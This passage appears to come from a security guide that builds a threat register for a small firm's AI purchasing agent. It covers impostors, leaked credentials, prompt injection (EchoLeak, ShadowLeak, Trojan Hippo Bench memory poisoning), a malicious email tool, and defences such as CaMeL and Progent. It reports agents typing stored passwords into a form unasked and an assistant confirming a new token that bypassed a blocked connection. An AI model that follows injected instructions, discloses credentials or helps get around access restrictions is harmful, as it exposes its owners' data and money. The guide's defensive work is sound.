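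An attacker who controls the first route must not be able to control the second. If a supplier emails new bank details, the bookkeeper phones the number in the original contract, not the one in the email, and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. Doug and Mira made the mistake of asking the suspect account itself. A different app is not enough if an attacker can reset its password through the compromised mailbox.

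Each "yes" should also approve only one action. Claude Code can send its permission requests to a chat app, each with a five-letter ID. The user replies "yes" or "no" with that ID, and Claude Code ignores a reply whose ID does not match an open request. Anyone who can reply can approve, so Anthropic warns developers to offer this only on channels that authenticate the sender, and advises users to put only people they trust with that authority on the channel's allow-list. The furniture maker would do better with two lists, since all twelve employees need to talk to the agent but only two or three should approve payments.

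Confirmation takes little time if it is rarely needed. Confirming fifteen changes of bank details a year, at ten minutes each, takes two and a half hours. The rule should name a deputy for when the bookkeeper is away, and it must have no exception for emergencies, because an impostor can invent an emergency.

### Completing row R2

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | R2 |
| Threat | Someone poses as a supplier, a manager or another agent, or asks for something they have no right to, and the firm pays or informs them |
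| Flow and boundary | Supplier's email to the agent; team chat to the agent; timber supplier's agent to the agent |
| Initial risk | 3 a year, about $8,000 each. Worst case: a large invoice paid to an impostor; about $60,000, perhaps once in 5 years |
| Mitigation | The gateway checks DMARC and addresses on file; chat permissions use account IDs; code limits access by sender and channel; an employee confirms new bank details, new delivery addresses and large orders by phone |
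| How it works | Prevents; the access limits also limit the harm |
| What remains | A genuine account under an attacker's control, used for requests that need no phone call; a lookalike domain that an employee approves as a new supplier; an employee who misuses their own access |
| Residual risk | 1 every 2 years, about $6,500 each. Worst case: about $60,000, perhaps once in 50 years |
| Row owner | Bookkeeper |
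| Test | Every quarter, 20 false requests by email and chat, including a lookalike domain and the manager's display name on another account |

The figures are guesses, but the firm can show how it reached them. Of the three successful requests a year, it assumes that 2.5 come from impostors' own accounts or from people without authority, and 0.5 from genuine accounts that an attacker controls. If sender checks and access limits let through a tenth of the first group, and phone calls stop half of the second, that leaves 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 successful requests a year. The average cost per successful request also falls, because phone calls stop most of the large payments. Expected losses drop from $24,000 to $3,250 a year.

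OpenClaw rates the likelihood of a forged sender on its allow-lists as low. The furniture maker's initial estimate is higher because its mailbox accepts email from anyone.

The guess about how many fraudulent requests come from genuine accounts is the most likely to change. If the new checks lead attackers to break into suppliers' mailboxes instead, and these requests rise from 0.5 to 2 a year, the residual risk becomes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 a year, even though the checks work as well as before. The bookkeeper should therefore revise the row whenever a supplier reports a break-in.

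## Leaked credentials

Every check in rows R1 and R2 runs in the software around the agent. Someone who steals the agent's mailbox token can bypass them all by signing in to the mail service directly. Row R3 covers this threat, and the first step is to list the credentials that could be stolen.

### What the agent holds

| Credential | What it is for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
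| Mailbox access token | Reading and sending the firm's purchasing email | Read every quote, send orders as the firm, and reset the password of any account registered to that mailbox |
| Chat bot token | Signing the agent in to the team chat | Read the agent's channels and post false price comparisons in its name |
| Webhook secret | Proving that a notice of a new message comes from the chat service | Send the gateway invented messages, complete with the purchasing manager's account ID |
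| Model provider key | Identifying the firm to the provider, which bills it | Run up a bill, and read any saved files that the key opens |
| Private key for the timber supplier's link | Identifying the firm's agent to the supplier's | Place orders that the supplier has every reason to fulfil |
| File server password | Opening the budget, order history and supplier directory | Read the budget, or change the address on file for a supplier |
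| Keys for other tools, such as a haulier's booking service | Arranging deliveries | Cancel or redirect a delivery |

A webhook is an automatic message that one service sends another when something happens. The gateway uses webhooks to identify which account wrote each chat message, so a thief with the webhook secret could pass as any employee and defeat the account checks in R2. This risk is easy to underrate because the secret doesn't open any files.

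Most of these credentials work for anyone who has them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points out that neither an API key (a fixed password for programs) nor a bearer token (a token that works for whoever presents it) proves who is calling.

### Where credentials leak

Credentials usually start in a configuration file, and they can leak when people copy, back up or publish a folder without checking every file in it. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. Only about 2% of the 103,617 repositories with such a file exposed a secret, but one of the secrets was a database company's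 admin-level cloud key. Radware's *The New .env* reports that secrets, including Telegram bot tokens, also appear in the files of standing instructions that developers write for their agents.

Any secret in a file that the agent opens enters the model's context and so reaches the model provider. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded what coding agents sent to Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked to look around and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. An agent given that prompt is likely to read configuration files, so the rate for other tasks is probably lower. Once a secret is on the provider's servers, the firm no longer controls who can read it or how long it is kept, even if no attacker has obtained it.

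Logs may also hold copies of credentials if they record each command and its result, and an agent may save a working login in its notes for next time. Apiiro found secrets in published chat transcripts and memory files too.

Finally, the agent may send out a credential itself. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software, on agents built with OpenClaw. Researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it typed all its stored passwords and keys into a visible field, although nobody had asked for them. Another handed over a token and then advised revoking it. R2 covers requests from impostors, but the agent filling in the form leaked its credentials without being deceived about who was asking.

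### One file, ten sessions

NordLayer, another security vendor, described two incidents in November 2026. In the first, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and the login for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

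Later the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It then read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and which often include passwords. This exposed more credentials, which the assistant recognised as a leak and recommended replacing.

The project team caused much of this by keeping one necessary token in a file with several unnecessary secrets. If the token had been in its own file, the first ten sessions would have exposed only that token. TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, and NordLayer did not name the company, so the only harm may have been the work of replacing the passwords.

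In the second incident, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system. The company's official connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Restricting one credential achieves little if users can create another without that restriction. The furniture maker should therefore let only an administrator create tokens for its mailbox and chat.

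### Moltbook's database

A firm can also lose credentials through a service that stores them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, each agent signs in with its own token. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding the tokens of about 1.5 million agents open to anyone on the internet.

Moltbook, whose founder had said publicly that AI wrote all its code, kept its data with Supabase, a database service. Web pages that use Supabase can safely contain a public key if the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules. Wiz could use the key in the site's code to read the agents' tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, and to edit posts that other agents would read.

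The figure of 1.5 million overstates how many people were affected, because only about 17,000 people owned those agents. A stolen Moltbook token gave control of only a Moltbook account, but some private conversations contained OpenAI keys that agents had shared in plain text. Those keys could cost their owners money outside Moltbook.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook made its last repair at 01:00, just over three hours later. Securing the database does not disable a token that someone has already copied, and Wiz's timeline lists only repairs to the database. An agent's owner in this position should replace the token without waiting to learn whether anyone copied it.

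### A broker between the model and the secret

The surest way to stop a model from disclosing a credential is never to give it one. A **credential broker** is a program that holds the credentials and adds the right one after the model proposes an action. In the purchasing agent, the model would propose an order and the broker would add the credential needed to place it.

1. The model asks to send a text to the supplier on order 1182. The request contains no token.
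2. The policy check looks up the address and decides whether the email may go.
3. The broker, which runs under an account whose files the agent cannot open, adds the mailbox token and calls the mail service.
4. The broker removes any credential from the service's answer and passes the rest back to the model.

Prismor describes a simpler version for Claude Code. The model writes a placeholder where the secret belongs, and code replaces it with the secret just before the command runs. If the command prints the secret, a filter turns it back into the placeholder. A test of several ordinary commands found no leaks. But the secret is briefly inside a command that the model wrote, and a filter that searches for the exact text would miss the secret printed backwards. A broker that makes the call itself avoids this weakness.

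The broker must also restrict each credential to one destination. Otherwise the agent could ask it to call a stranger's server, and the broker would send the mailbox token there.

A broker would have protected the access token in NordLayer's first incident, but it would have protected the other passwords in the file only if the company had moved those too. It would not have helped at Moltbook, which held its own copies of the tokens. It also does not help when an employee pastes a password into the team chat.

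An agent that cannot see a credential can still misuse it. If a malicious email causes the purchasing agent to order 4,000 boards, the broker adds a valid token to that order as it would to any other. The broker is then a confused deputy, so it needs the same limits on recipients and amounts as the agent. Row R4 covers how an attacker gains that influence over the agent.

### Separate identities and narrow permissions

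The agent should have its own account with each service. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that if an agent borrows an employee's login, the log may not show which of them acted. The firm can also shut down a separate account without locking anyone else out. If the furniture maker adds a second agent to book deliveries, that agent needs its own accounts too.

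Each account should have only the permissions its work requires. The mailbox token can allow reading and sending messages but not deleting them or setting up automatic forwarding. A thief could use forwarding to keep receiving mail after losing the token. The firm can cap monthly spending on the model provider key and limit the chat bot to one channel.

Broad permissions increase the damage from stolen credentials. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift, an AI sales chat agent, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales records. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, reports that they took data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for further credentials. Kovalsky, whose employer sells security products, also says the tokens gave more access than any single task required. Narrower tokens would not have prevented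 the theft, but they would have given the attackers access to less data.

### A 90-day token and a 15-minute token

A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. If a token leaks at a random moment in its life, it has half that life left on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute one.

Short-lived tokens help most when the thief acts slowly. If someone finds a token in a log a day after it leaks, a 90-day token will still work in 89 cases out of 90, but a 15-minute token will have expired. A program that receives the token as soon as it leaks could still copy much of a small firm's mailbox in the 7.5 minutes that a 15-minute token has left on average.

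The agent runs 24 hours a day, so its software must get a new 15-minute token 96 times a day. It usually does this with a second credential, a refresh token, which lasts much longer. If both tokens are in the same file, a thief who copies the file can renew access just as the agent does. The next table assumes that the refresh token has no expiry date.

| What leaks | Average access if nobody notices | Average access if the firm revokes everything after 3 days |
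|---|---|---|
| 90-day token | 45 days | 2.95 days |
| 15-minute token alone | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15-minute token and its refresh token | No limit | 3 days |

In the last row, the short-lived token does slightly worse than the 90-day token, because the 90-day token eventually expires. The firm should therefore keep the refresh token in the broker and let only the short-lived token leave it.

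Some services also make each refresh token work only once and issue a new one with every renewal. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the agent's own attempt to renew fails within 15 minutes. The service then receives the same token twice and can cancel all access that came from it. A lost connection during a renewal can trigger the same response and lock the agent out, so someone has to be able to sign it in again.

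The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, December 2025) sets a baseline token lifetime for US federal agencies and cloud providers, and allows it to vary with other protections, such as revocation and theft detection. This is sensible, because a stolen long-lived token does less harm if the service detects the theft and cancels the token within minutes.

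### Tokens that need a key

A service can also require whoever presents a token to prove they hold the matching private key. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), and considers it effective against many kinds of token theft.

1. The gateway creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one when it asks for a token.
2. The service that issues the token records a fingerprint of the public key in it.
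3. With each request, the gateway sends a short statement signed with the private key. The statement includes the address of the request, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service that receives the request checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. It can also reject a number that it has seen before.

A thief who finds only the token in a log cannot produce the signature needed to use it. Mutual TLS gives much the same protection at the connection level. The gateway proves that it holds a private key when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that key.

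The private key must be stored separately from the token, or one leak will expose both. The firm can keep the key in a hardware chip that signs without revealing it, but an intruder who controls the gateway could still use the chip to sign. The bigger obstacle for a small firm is that the service has to support the method. The furniture maker can agree on mutual TLS with the timber supplier, but it cannot add key-bound tokens to a chat service that issues ordinary bot tokens.

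### Finding leaks and revoking credentials

The gateway can search outgoing messages for credentials. Apiiro warns that common scanners look for the typical formats of keys and mostly miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. The furniture maker can do better because the broker has the firm's actual credentials and can search for those exact values and their common encodings. The search should cover web forms, logs and the agent's notes as well as email. It would still miss a credential shown in an image. In one Okta test, an agent refused to type a token into a chat but posted a screenshot that showed it.

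The firm can also leave a decoy, such as a false password in the agent's configuration folder. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt to sign in with it is a sign that someone has read the folder.

A firm should revoke a leaked credential before investigating the leak. Many owners never revoke theirs. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports on a study of 64,024 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service. Of these, 88% still worked, their median age was five years, and 84% gave full administrator access.

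Revoking one token may not be enough. Services that check every token against a central list reject a revoked token at once, but others check only the signature and expiry date, so a stolen token keeps working until it expires. The firm also has to cancel refresh tokens and open sessions. Guidance by specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), also calls for blocking the agent's outgoing connections during an incident.

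For each credential in the first table, the furniture maker should write down where to cancel it and who has the right to do so. Larger organisations find this hard too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants list credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

### NIST's project on agent identity

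Most of these measures are older than AI agents, and NIST is working out how to apply them to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project and asked for advice on it, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how it can prove its authority for a particular action.

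The proposal builds on existing standards. OAuth lets an owner grant limited access through tokens, SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across several systems. The first phase covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That phase would therefore help the furniture maker manage its own agent, but not decide how far to trust an external one.

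The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published several documents:

- In August, *Back to the Future* criticised shared logins, long-lived keys and broad permissions.
- On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting tokens.
- On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed, with ten principles for such systems.

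Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles, under which each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems. Until that guide appears, a small firm has good principles from NIST but no instructions for building the system. For anyone looking for the project, NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper has "AI", because of an executive order.

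### Completing row R3

The furniture maker keeps its credentials in a broker, gives the agent its own accounts and uses mailbox tokens that expire after 15 minutes. It agrees with the timber supplier to use mutual TLS. The chat service offers only a permanent bot token, so the firm limits that token to one channel and replaces it every three months.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | R3 |
| Threat | A password, key or token ends up in a message, a log or an exposed file, and a thief signs in directly, reads the firm's mail and sends orders in its name |
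| Flow and boundary | Every flow that uses a credential; the firm to the mail service, chat company, model provider and timber supplier |
| Initial risk | 1 every 2 years, about $10,000 each. Worst case: a thief takes all the credentials at once; about $80,000, perhaps once in 20 years |
| Mitigation | A broker adds credentials after the policy check; the agent has its own accounts with narrow permissions; mailbox tokens last 15 minutes; the supplier link uses mutual TLS; code searches outgoing text and logs for credentials; a decoy password raises an alarm; a written list shows how to revoke each credential |
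| How it works | Prevents, detects and limits |
| What remains | A thief who uses a mailbox token before it expires; the permanent chat token; a break-in at the broker or at a service that stores the firm's credentials; an agent that misuses the broker without seeing a secret (see R4) |
| Residual risk | 1 every 10 years, about $9,000 each. Worst case: about $80,000, perhaps once in 100 years |
| Row owner | Managing director, who can cancel every account |
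| Test | Every quarter, search the agent's context, logs and notes for live credentials; revoke one token and time how long the old one keeps working |

The firm guesses that two credentials a year now leak, and that a thief finds and uses one in four. It expects the new measures to cut leaks to 0.8 a year and the share that thieves use to one in eight, which gives 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 thefts a year. The expected loss falls from $5,000 to $900 a year.

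Narrow permissions make most thefts cheaper, but the average cost of a theft hardly changes because the worst case accounts for $800 of the remaining $900. The broker keeps every credential in one place, so a break-in there would cost as much as the theft of the old configuration file. If the firm has money for one more measure in this row, it should spend it on protecting the broker.

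## Compromised agents

Row R4 covers an agent that an attacker steers. The attacker doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent already has access to the mailbox, the order history and the link to the timber supplier.

Restarting a compromised agent ends few of these attacks, because it clears the model's context but keeps the agent's memory, tools and accounts.

| Route | Example at the furniture maker | How long it lasts | Does a restart end it? |
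|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a message | A quote contains a line telling the agent to send its budget | Until the text leaves the context | Yes, but the attack begins again if the agent rereads the email |
| Poisoned memory | The agent saves that line in its notes on suppliers | Until someone deletes the note | No |
| Malicious tool or update | A new version of a freight calculator copies everything it receives | Until someone removes it | No, because the agent loads the tool again |
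| Stolen account | A thief signs in to the agent's control panel and changes its standing instructions | Until the firm locks the thief out and reverses the changes | No |
| Compromised agent at the other end | An attacker controls the timber supplier's agent | Until the supplier repairs it | No, and the firm cannot restart that agent |

An attack by one route can open another. For example, a hostile email can plant a note in the agent's memory that remains long after the email has left the context. After an attack, the firm should stop the agent and revoke its credentials as in R3. Before restarting the agent, it should remove the hostile email, restore the memory from a copy made before the attack, and reinstall the tools from versions it trusts. The firm needs its logs (R7) to work out when the attack began and therefore which copy to restore.

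### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats, so an outsider's email could enter the model's context alongside confidential documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the flaw, exploited this. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and Microsoft's prompt injection filter missed them. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, the answer caused the employee's software to send confidential data to an outside server without the employee clicking anything.

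Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected a customer, so only Microsoft could repair the flaw. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Neither knew of any customer who had lost data. Microsoft reportedly began stripping certain links and images from incoming external email, and added options to keep external messages away from Copilot in some situations. The purchasing agent could adopt the first change but not the second, because its job is to read external messages.

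Similar flaws have appeared since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. The data left from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might have seen nothing. The provider fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025. Microsoft has disclosed another Copilot flaw, with a 2026 catalogue number, that let an outsider extract information. Microsoft had fixed it before the disclosure.

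### A tool that copied every email

postmark-mcp was a free tool that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The security company Koi found that its developer had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server.

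ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were active. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he deleted the package without replying. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept copying email. Each user had to uninstall the tool and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

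A policy check between the model and this tool would have approved every message, because the model addressed each one to a single recipient and the tool added the second afterwards. The recipient check therefore has to examine the message after every third-party tool has finished with it. At the furniture maker, the credential broker from R3 can do this because it calls the mail service itself.

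Three other measures reduce the risk from tools.

- **A tool allow-list** names the tools the agent may load. It keeps out a tool that an employee adds on impulse, but postmark-mcp would probably have earned a place on many such lists during its fifteen honest versions.
- **A pinned version** is one exact version that the software may not update by itself. A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have escaped, while one that first installed the tool a week later and pinned 1.0.16 would have preserved the malicious line. Pinning also preserves old security flaws, so someone has to review each update and decide when to install it.
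- **Isolation** means running each tool under its own restricted account, with only the files and network connections it needs. A freight calculator needs weights and postcodes, and has no reason to reach the mailbox. Isolation would not have protected the emails that passed through postmark-mcp, because handling email was its job and the copies left by the same service as the originals.

### Trojan Hippo Bench

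A hostile instruction in an agent's memory is harder to notice than a hostile email, because the harm may come weeks after the instruction was stored. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) measured this risk on a simulated assistant that reads and sends email and remembers earlier sessions.

The attacker controls only the sender, subject and text of incoming emails. They know how the assistant works but cannot edit its instructions, open its memory or sign in to the user's account. The assistant first reads the attacker's email and saves an instruction from it. In a later session, when the user mentions their finances, health, taxes, identity documents or a legal case, the saved instruction leads the assistant to email those details to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if all the personal information in the user's message reaches the attacker.

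A program wrote the attack emails by trial and error, improving them over up to 40 rounds. Das and colleagues then tested the best ones on new cases, using 60 runs for each result. After 100 harmless sessions, attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. The order of the harmless sessions strongly affected two of the four kinds of memory, so small differences between kinds mean little.

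The next table shows how four defences affected Gemini 3.1 Pro when the assistant's memory was a searchable archive of past conversations. The third column is an average over seven kinds of ordinary task with no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier advice |
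| Save nothing from a session that has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything learned from email |
| Cut each saved entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Details in long entries |
| Label anything from outside, and block sending in any session that has used it | 0% | 71% | Reading an email and answering it |

The last defence labels an instruction that arrives by email as "outside" when the assistant saves it. A new session that retrieves the instruction gets the same label, and code blocks all sending from labelled sessions. The attack therefore provably cannot finish, however the email is worded. The proof assumes that labels follow the data everywhere, including when the assistant rewrites an old note as a new one.

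The 71% is misleading for the purchasing agent because the tasks this defence prevents include the agent's main job. The firm can keep the labels but replace the ban on sending with the access limits from R2, extended to cover saved notes and recipients. A session that has read Hartley Timber's emails, or a note based on them, may write only to Hartley or the team chat, and a session that compares several suppliers' quotes may write only to the team chat. A planted instruction can then still make the agent write a bad message, but the agent cannot send the budget to a stranger.

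The agent's notes should also be short and readable. Das and colleagues point out that a searchable archive may leave no trace that a user can inspect. Notes consisting only of fields for price, delivery date and minimum order have little room for an instruction, and an employee can check them in a few minutes.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Restricting where messages can go limits the harm a steered model can do. A more ambitious defence tries to prevent outside text from steering it at all, by separating the model that chooses actions from the one that reads what strangers write. Willison proposed this separation in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on it in CaMeL, a design they published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. If the purchasing manager asked for a comparison of oak prices, a CaMeL version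 of the agent would take these steps.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that fetches each supplier's latest quote, extracts the price and delivery date, compares them with the budget and posts the result in the team chat.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and fetches the emails. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the prices and dates.
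4. The code keeps a record of where each value came from and checks the firm's rules before every action.

An instruction in a quote, such as "send me your budget", cannot add a step to the program. The quote can still contain a false price, and it can affect which of the planned steps the code takes. If the program asks for a sample whenever a price is below £15, a supplier can trigger that request by quoting £14. The rules in step 4 can stop data from going to an address that an attacker has altered, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

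Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, splitting the work among several agents with one owner. They ran 949 attacks for each model and setup. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. But nearly all the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much CaMeL helps newer models.

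CaMeL's effect on task completion was clearer. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before receiving any data.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, used harder attacks and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They took 40 attacks that the model resisted and used another model to rewrite them. The new versions fitted the subject of the user's task, waited for a condition to be met, and changed only the content of an action, such as the recipient or the amount. Without a defence, seven of the 40 succeeded. With CaMeL, only one did, but the agent completed 11 of its 40 tasks.

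The two studies used different tasks and models, so the furniture maker's loss could be anywhere in this range or outside it. CaMeL also needs someone to write a full description of what each tool returns. It suits comparing quotes, because the steps are the same every time, but not negotiation, because the agent cannot plan its third email until it has read the answer to the second.

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, one agent read a database that contained a hidden instruction, and a second agent summarised the data without following the instruction. The second agent then put the summary into its request to a third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was secure by itself, but the text lost its "untrusted"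 label as it passed between them. Sending instructions and data between agents separately, with code to enforce the separation, stopped all the attacks in the main test but lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. If the furniture maker uses one component to read emails and another to plan, it needs the same separation between them.

### Rules for each action

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action against a list of rules. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. If the request is to confirm order 1182 with Hartley Timber, the rules might allow the agent to open that order and email Hartley's address, and code would block any other action.

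An agent often finds during a task that it needs more access, so the model may propose new rules. An attacker's email could influence that proposal, so code checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once, while those that widen it need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. These tests automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on the first benchmark, no attack succeeded. However, GPT-4o is now an old model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that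 Progent withstood an attack designed to beat it, but warns that the attack may have been weak.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it sits between the agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, and give the example of a seller who manipulates an agent into preferring its product. This is a serious gap for a purchasing agent, because a seller can write a quote that persuades the agent to rank it first without breaking any rule about tools.

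### Filters and trained models

Filters that look for hostile text and models trained to resist it are much easier to adopt, and they can do well in tests. On the 40 harder cases from Chang and colleagues, a filter called PromptArmor let three attacks through while the agent completed 36 of its tasks. With CaMeL, one attack got through and the agent completed 11 tasks. On those figures alone, most firms would choose the filter.

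Other results were worse. With Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, seven of the 40 attacks succeeded, as many as against the undefended agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands, using cases where attacks often succeed. Filters made for chatbots let about 44% of the attacks through. Stricter instructions to the model reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but their effect on ordinary work varied from model to model.

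These rates may not hold for a new kind of email, and an email that gets past the filter can make the agent do anything its permissions allow. A rule in code limits the agent however the email is worded. If the software works correctly, no email from Hartley will cause the agent to write to anyone except Hartley and the team chat.

A filter is still worth adding if it is cheap and blocks few real quotes, since it may stop attacks that the rules let through. But the firm should not treat the filter as a reason to give the agent wider permissions.

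### The supplier's agent

The timber supplier's agent signs its messages with a key that the two firms agreed on. The signature shows which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent is behaving properly, because an agent steered by an attacker still signs with the same key. The furniture maker cannot inspect the memory or tools of the supplier's agent, and may not learn of a compromise until the supplier does.

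Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that passing information from one agent to another should not in itself make it more trusted. Their experiments cover agents working in a hierarchy for the same user, and they leave agents that deal with each other as equals to future work. But the principle applies at least as strongly between two companies. The purchasing agent should treat a signed message as a claim by the supplier, never as an instruction.

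The furniture maker can enforce this with a fixed format. A message on the link may contain an order number, item, quantity, price and delivery date, and code rejects anything else. Free text goes to an employee, not to the model. The code compares each field with the firm's own order record. It accepts a confirmation of 400 boards at £18 only if that is what the firm ordered, and holds any change for the purchasing manager. Bank details cannot be changed over this link.

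These checks do not show whether a well-formed message is true. A compromised agent can confirm an order that it never passed to the warehouse, and the furniture maker will discover this when the timber fails to arrive. To limit the loss, the furniture maker pays after delivery and keeps no more than $15,000 of open orders on the link. It also has a switch that closes the link without stopping the rest of the agent. The two companies have agreed that each will telephone the other if its own agent is compromised.

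### Completing row R4

The furniture maker splits R4 into three sub-rows. R4a and R4b concern its own agent, and R4c concerns the supplier's.

The mitigation for R4a uses CaMeL's separation of models but not its whole design. One model, which has no tools, reads each quote separately and fills in a form. A second model works from the forms. In a negotiation, the agent has to read the supplier's full text, so code limits that session to that supplier's records, and an employee approves any message that makes an offer.

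| Column | R4a: own agent, hostile inputs | R4b: own agent, hostile software | R4c: supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Text in an email or a saved note steers the agent, which discloses data or places a bad order | A tool or update copies the firm's data or changes what the agent does | An attacker steers the supplier's agent, which sends false confirmations or changes |
| Flow and boundary | Supplier's email to the agent; the agent's notes | Outside software to the firm's server | Timber supplier's agent to the agent |
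| Initial risk | 2 a year, about $6,000 each. Worst case: a large order the firm cannot cancel; about $60,000, perhaps once in 10 years | 1 every 10 years, about $20,000 each. Worst case: months of copied email; about $80,000, perhaps once in 50 years | 1 every 5 years, about $10,000 each. Worst case: production stops for lack of timber; about $40,000, perhaps once in 25 years |
| Mitigation | A reader without tools; labels on outside text; limits on recipients and order size; approval of offers; a filter | Tool allow-list; pinned versions; isolation; a check on the final message | Fixed format; comparison with order records; payment after delivery; a cap on open orders; a switch to close the link |
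| How it works | Prevents and limits | Prevents, detects and limits | Prevents and limits |
| What remains | Harmful actions inside the permissions the agent needs, such as choosing a worse supplier or accepting a false delivery date | A malicious version that passes review; misuse of data the tool needs | A false message that matches the records |
| Residual risk | 1 every 2 years, about $3,800 each. Worst case: about $60,000, perhaps once in 150 years | 1 every 40 years, about $12,500 each. Worst case: about $80,000, perhaps once in 400 years | 1 every 10 years, about $5,000 each. Worst case: about $15,000, perhaps once in 50 years |
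| Row owner | Purchasing manager | Managing director | Purchasing manager |
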